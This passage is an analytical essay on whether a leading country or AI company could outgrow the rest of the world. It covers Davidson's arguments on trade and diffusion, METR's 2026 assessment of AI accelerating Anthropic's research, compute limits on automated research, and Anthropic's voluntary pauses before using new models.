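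No country makes everything it needs, and computer chips depend on specialised suppliers in several countries. Davidson imagines that trade ends suddenly and everyone's output falls to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the total, and its output would soon recover if it were doubling every year or faster. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. His argument is convincing only if growth becomes that fast, since few governments would accept such a loss for a gain decades away.

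### Why diffusion is the harder objection

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover each technique, while others can copy it, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Rivals can train on the outputs of any AI the leader sells and take apart any robot it exports. Britain could not stop people from taking its machines abroad in parts, and the United States would have to stop software from leaving as well.

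American companies would also compete to sell abroad. AI could supply unlimited mental work, but factories, raw materials and manual workers are spread around the world. In Davidson's example, American AIs tell German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany. If several American AI companies compete for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

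A government could forbid these sales, but the country would be poorer at first, and its AI companies might lose customers to China. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to make that effort, by extending its existing controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized control of the government might also make it.

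Members of such a bloc would have a reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal partners left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a common ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear. A single country would not have this problem, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

He also considers resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to take control of energy in space could make the lead permanent. But it might get only a share in proportion to its economy, in which case space would preserve an existing dominance without creating one.

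### Could a company do it?

A company would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI before it could outgrow the world. Davidson suggests it might get one by being the first to automate AI research, and then keep it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

AI alone would not be enough, because the company would also need factories and machines. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month:

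$1 trillion × 2<sup>9</sup> = $512 trillion.

He estimated that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion even if nobody else built anything. Davidson later added that the relevant AI is the much better one that might exist after software has improved rapidly, which makes fast doubling more plausible.

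He considers the outcome possible but unlikely. A company would have one advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse any sale that would help rivals, while a government has to restrain many competing firms. Producing most of the world's innovation is also a much easier goal than outgrowing the world, because it doesn't require $400 trillion of machines.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

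The most detailed evidence on how far AI has sped up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on models, computing and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on tasks with clear answers about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

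Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, either because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic's models were less tuned to the tests.

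METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Given the estimated 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still could not make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

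Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so because these confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals don't yet know some of what it has learned and could use it quickly if they did. This is fairly good evidence of hoarding, though it doesn't show how far ahead Anthropic is.

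The acceleration would not have been clear from released models alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that those models could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up that year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

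Progress can also speed up without automation. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. METR's comparison period includes the first year of reasoning models, so their arrival alone is unlikely to explain a further doubling after October 2025.

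By contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It also found that AI had automated some parts of the work but people remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

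But in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The situation may have changed since October, or he may have been using the term for any useful help from AI, which the report had also found. A formal assessment deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. If both are accurate, though, Google DeepMind was not far behind Anthropic in benefiting from automation.

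OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports measurements of the company's use of AI agents, the number of experiments it runs and its score on its own version of the capabilities index. It describes coding agents as speeding up research but performing unevenly. All three leading companies are therefore automating parts of their research at about the same time, whereas the model gives one of them a head start. Even if only Anthropic had become twice as fast, it would produce at most a third of the results in a model of five otherwise equal laboratories.

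### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling overall progress requires speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in two steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

An AI's abilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. Let *m* be the normal growth rate of efficiency and *c* that of compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, efficiency has to grow at

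2(*m* + *c*) − *c* = 2*m* + *c*,

which is 2 + *c*/*m* times its old rate. If compute normally contributes as much as better methods, this is 3. If it contributes half as much, it is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research labour and experiments matter equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Making that progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires labour to become 4 to 9 times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates that a speed-up of about tenfold is now needed, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report.

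She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. When Britain and Bell Labs led, their researchers never worked ten times as fast as everyone else's. But the AI company as a whole still progressed only about twice as fast.

### Computing power as a limit

Cotra's square root is an assumption, and the future of automated research depends heavily on it. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If labour becomes *u* times as productive while computing power for experiments stays fixed, and the two start out equally important, progress in methods becomes

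(½*u*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

times as fast, where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*. Cotra's square root is the special case in which *σ* is 1.

| How easily labour replaces experiments | Labour 10 times as productive | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (*σ* = 0.5) | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cotra's assumption (*σ* = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Easily (*σ* = 2) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

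In the top row, even unlimited research labour can at most double progress in methods. Any leader would soon reach that limit and have to wait for more chips. In the bottom row, an AI that does the work of a thousand researchers could put the leader far ahead before anyone else noticed.

METR's estimate is some evidence against the top row, since methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the speed of overall progress. But if the true acceleration is 1.5 times, the low end of METR's interval, methods need to improve only 1.75 to 2 times as fast, so a strict limit on computing power is still barely possible.

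Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, analyzed Anthropic's report that its code output had risen eightfold (METR, 2026). He considers two possible explanations. One is that coding and other research work are poor substitutes, so people shifted their time to the other work. In that case, AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast. The other is that AI sped up coding much less, but extra code remained very useful. Not all of his colleagues agree with his assumptions.

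If each piece of useful code needed a fixed amount of other work, and coding had taken half of researchers' time, then cutting coding time to zero would only have doubled the output of useful code. An eightfold rise in code suggests that other work doesn't limit output this strictly. But the extra code may be much less useful than the old code. One reader pointed out that a team might test many more product ideas without finding good ones more often.

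Direct estimates have not settled whether research labour can replace computing power. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their basic estimate suggested that it can do so fairly easily. When they allowed for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models, their estimate suggested that the two are complements, as in the top row. The argument over acceleration from software alone therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, which suggests that they sometimes can't.

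A limit on computing power would slow a leader down, but it would not necessarily help its rivals catch up. A follower that copied the leader's methods but had half as many chips could run only half as many automated researchers and experiments, so it would work at about half the speed. Once everyone had the same methods, each actor's share of production would tend towards its share of computing power, so five laboratories could be assumed equal only if they had equal supplies of chips.

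### Will copying speed up too?

Both sides agree that AI could make research much faster, but they disagree about how long rivals would then take to copy the leader. The case for a local takeoff depends on rivals still needing months to copy a method when the leader needs only days to find the next one. A distributed takeoff requires either that copying speed up about as much as research does or that the leader keep getting most of its ideas from others.

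Leaks might become rarer if AIs replaced staff. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument assumed that people would still run the companies, but an automated laboratory would have few employees who could leave for a competitor, and rivals can't hire away an AI. That would matter because changing employers has been a real way for techniques to spread, as it was with Samuel Slater and Gordon Teal.

However, automation creates a new risk for the leader. Someone who copied the weights of its automated researcher would have the same automated research staff and could run it on any suitable chips. The company would have to protect one very valuable file instead of the knowledge of thousands of employees. This may be easier, but a single failure would do much more damage.

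Followers would also have automated researchers, which could search papers for hints, reconstruct a method from a graph of its results and test many possibilities at once. These would most help a rival that already had a strong model and plenty of chips. A country that first had to build a power station or a chip factory would gain little, because construction is unlikely to speed up as much as software research.

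A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which change more slowly than technology. Kokotajlo agreed and thought this made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change. He was unsure whether this effect would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads he had described.

Evidence since 2023 slightly favours the view that copying keeps pace when progress speeds up. Frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024, and later leads were mostly shorter than GPT-4's. But the shorter leads may partly reflect several companies' much higher spending on computing, and public rankings don't cover the internal use of unreleased models. An automated laboratory would have good reason to use its best model internally first, where competitors couldn't train their own models on its outputs.

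### Waiting before using a new model

Companies can also choose to give up part of a lead. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI at least doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

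On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several voluntary steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (described in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #197*). Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

The 14-day wait delays Anthropic by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the old model. Suppose the old model makes them eight times as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one would make them ten times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so the company loses 2.8 days. The loss is larger if the new model is a much bigger improvement, which is also when a pause to study it would be most useful.

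The six-week delay to training may not slow progress much either, because smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
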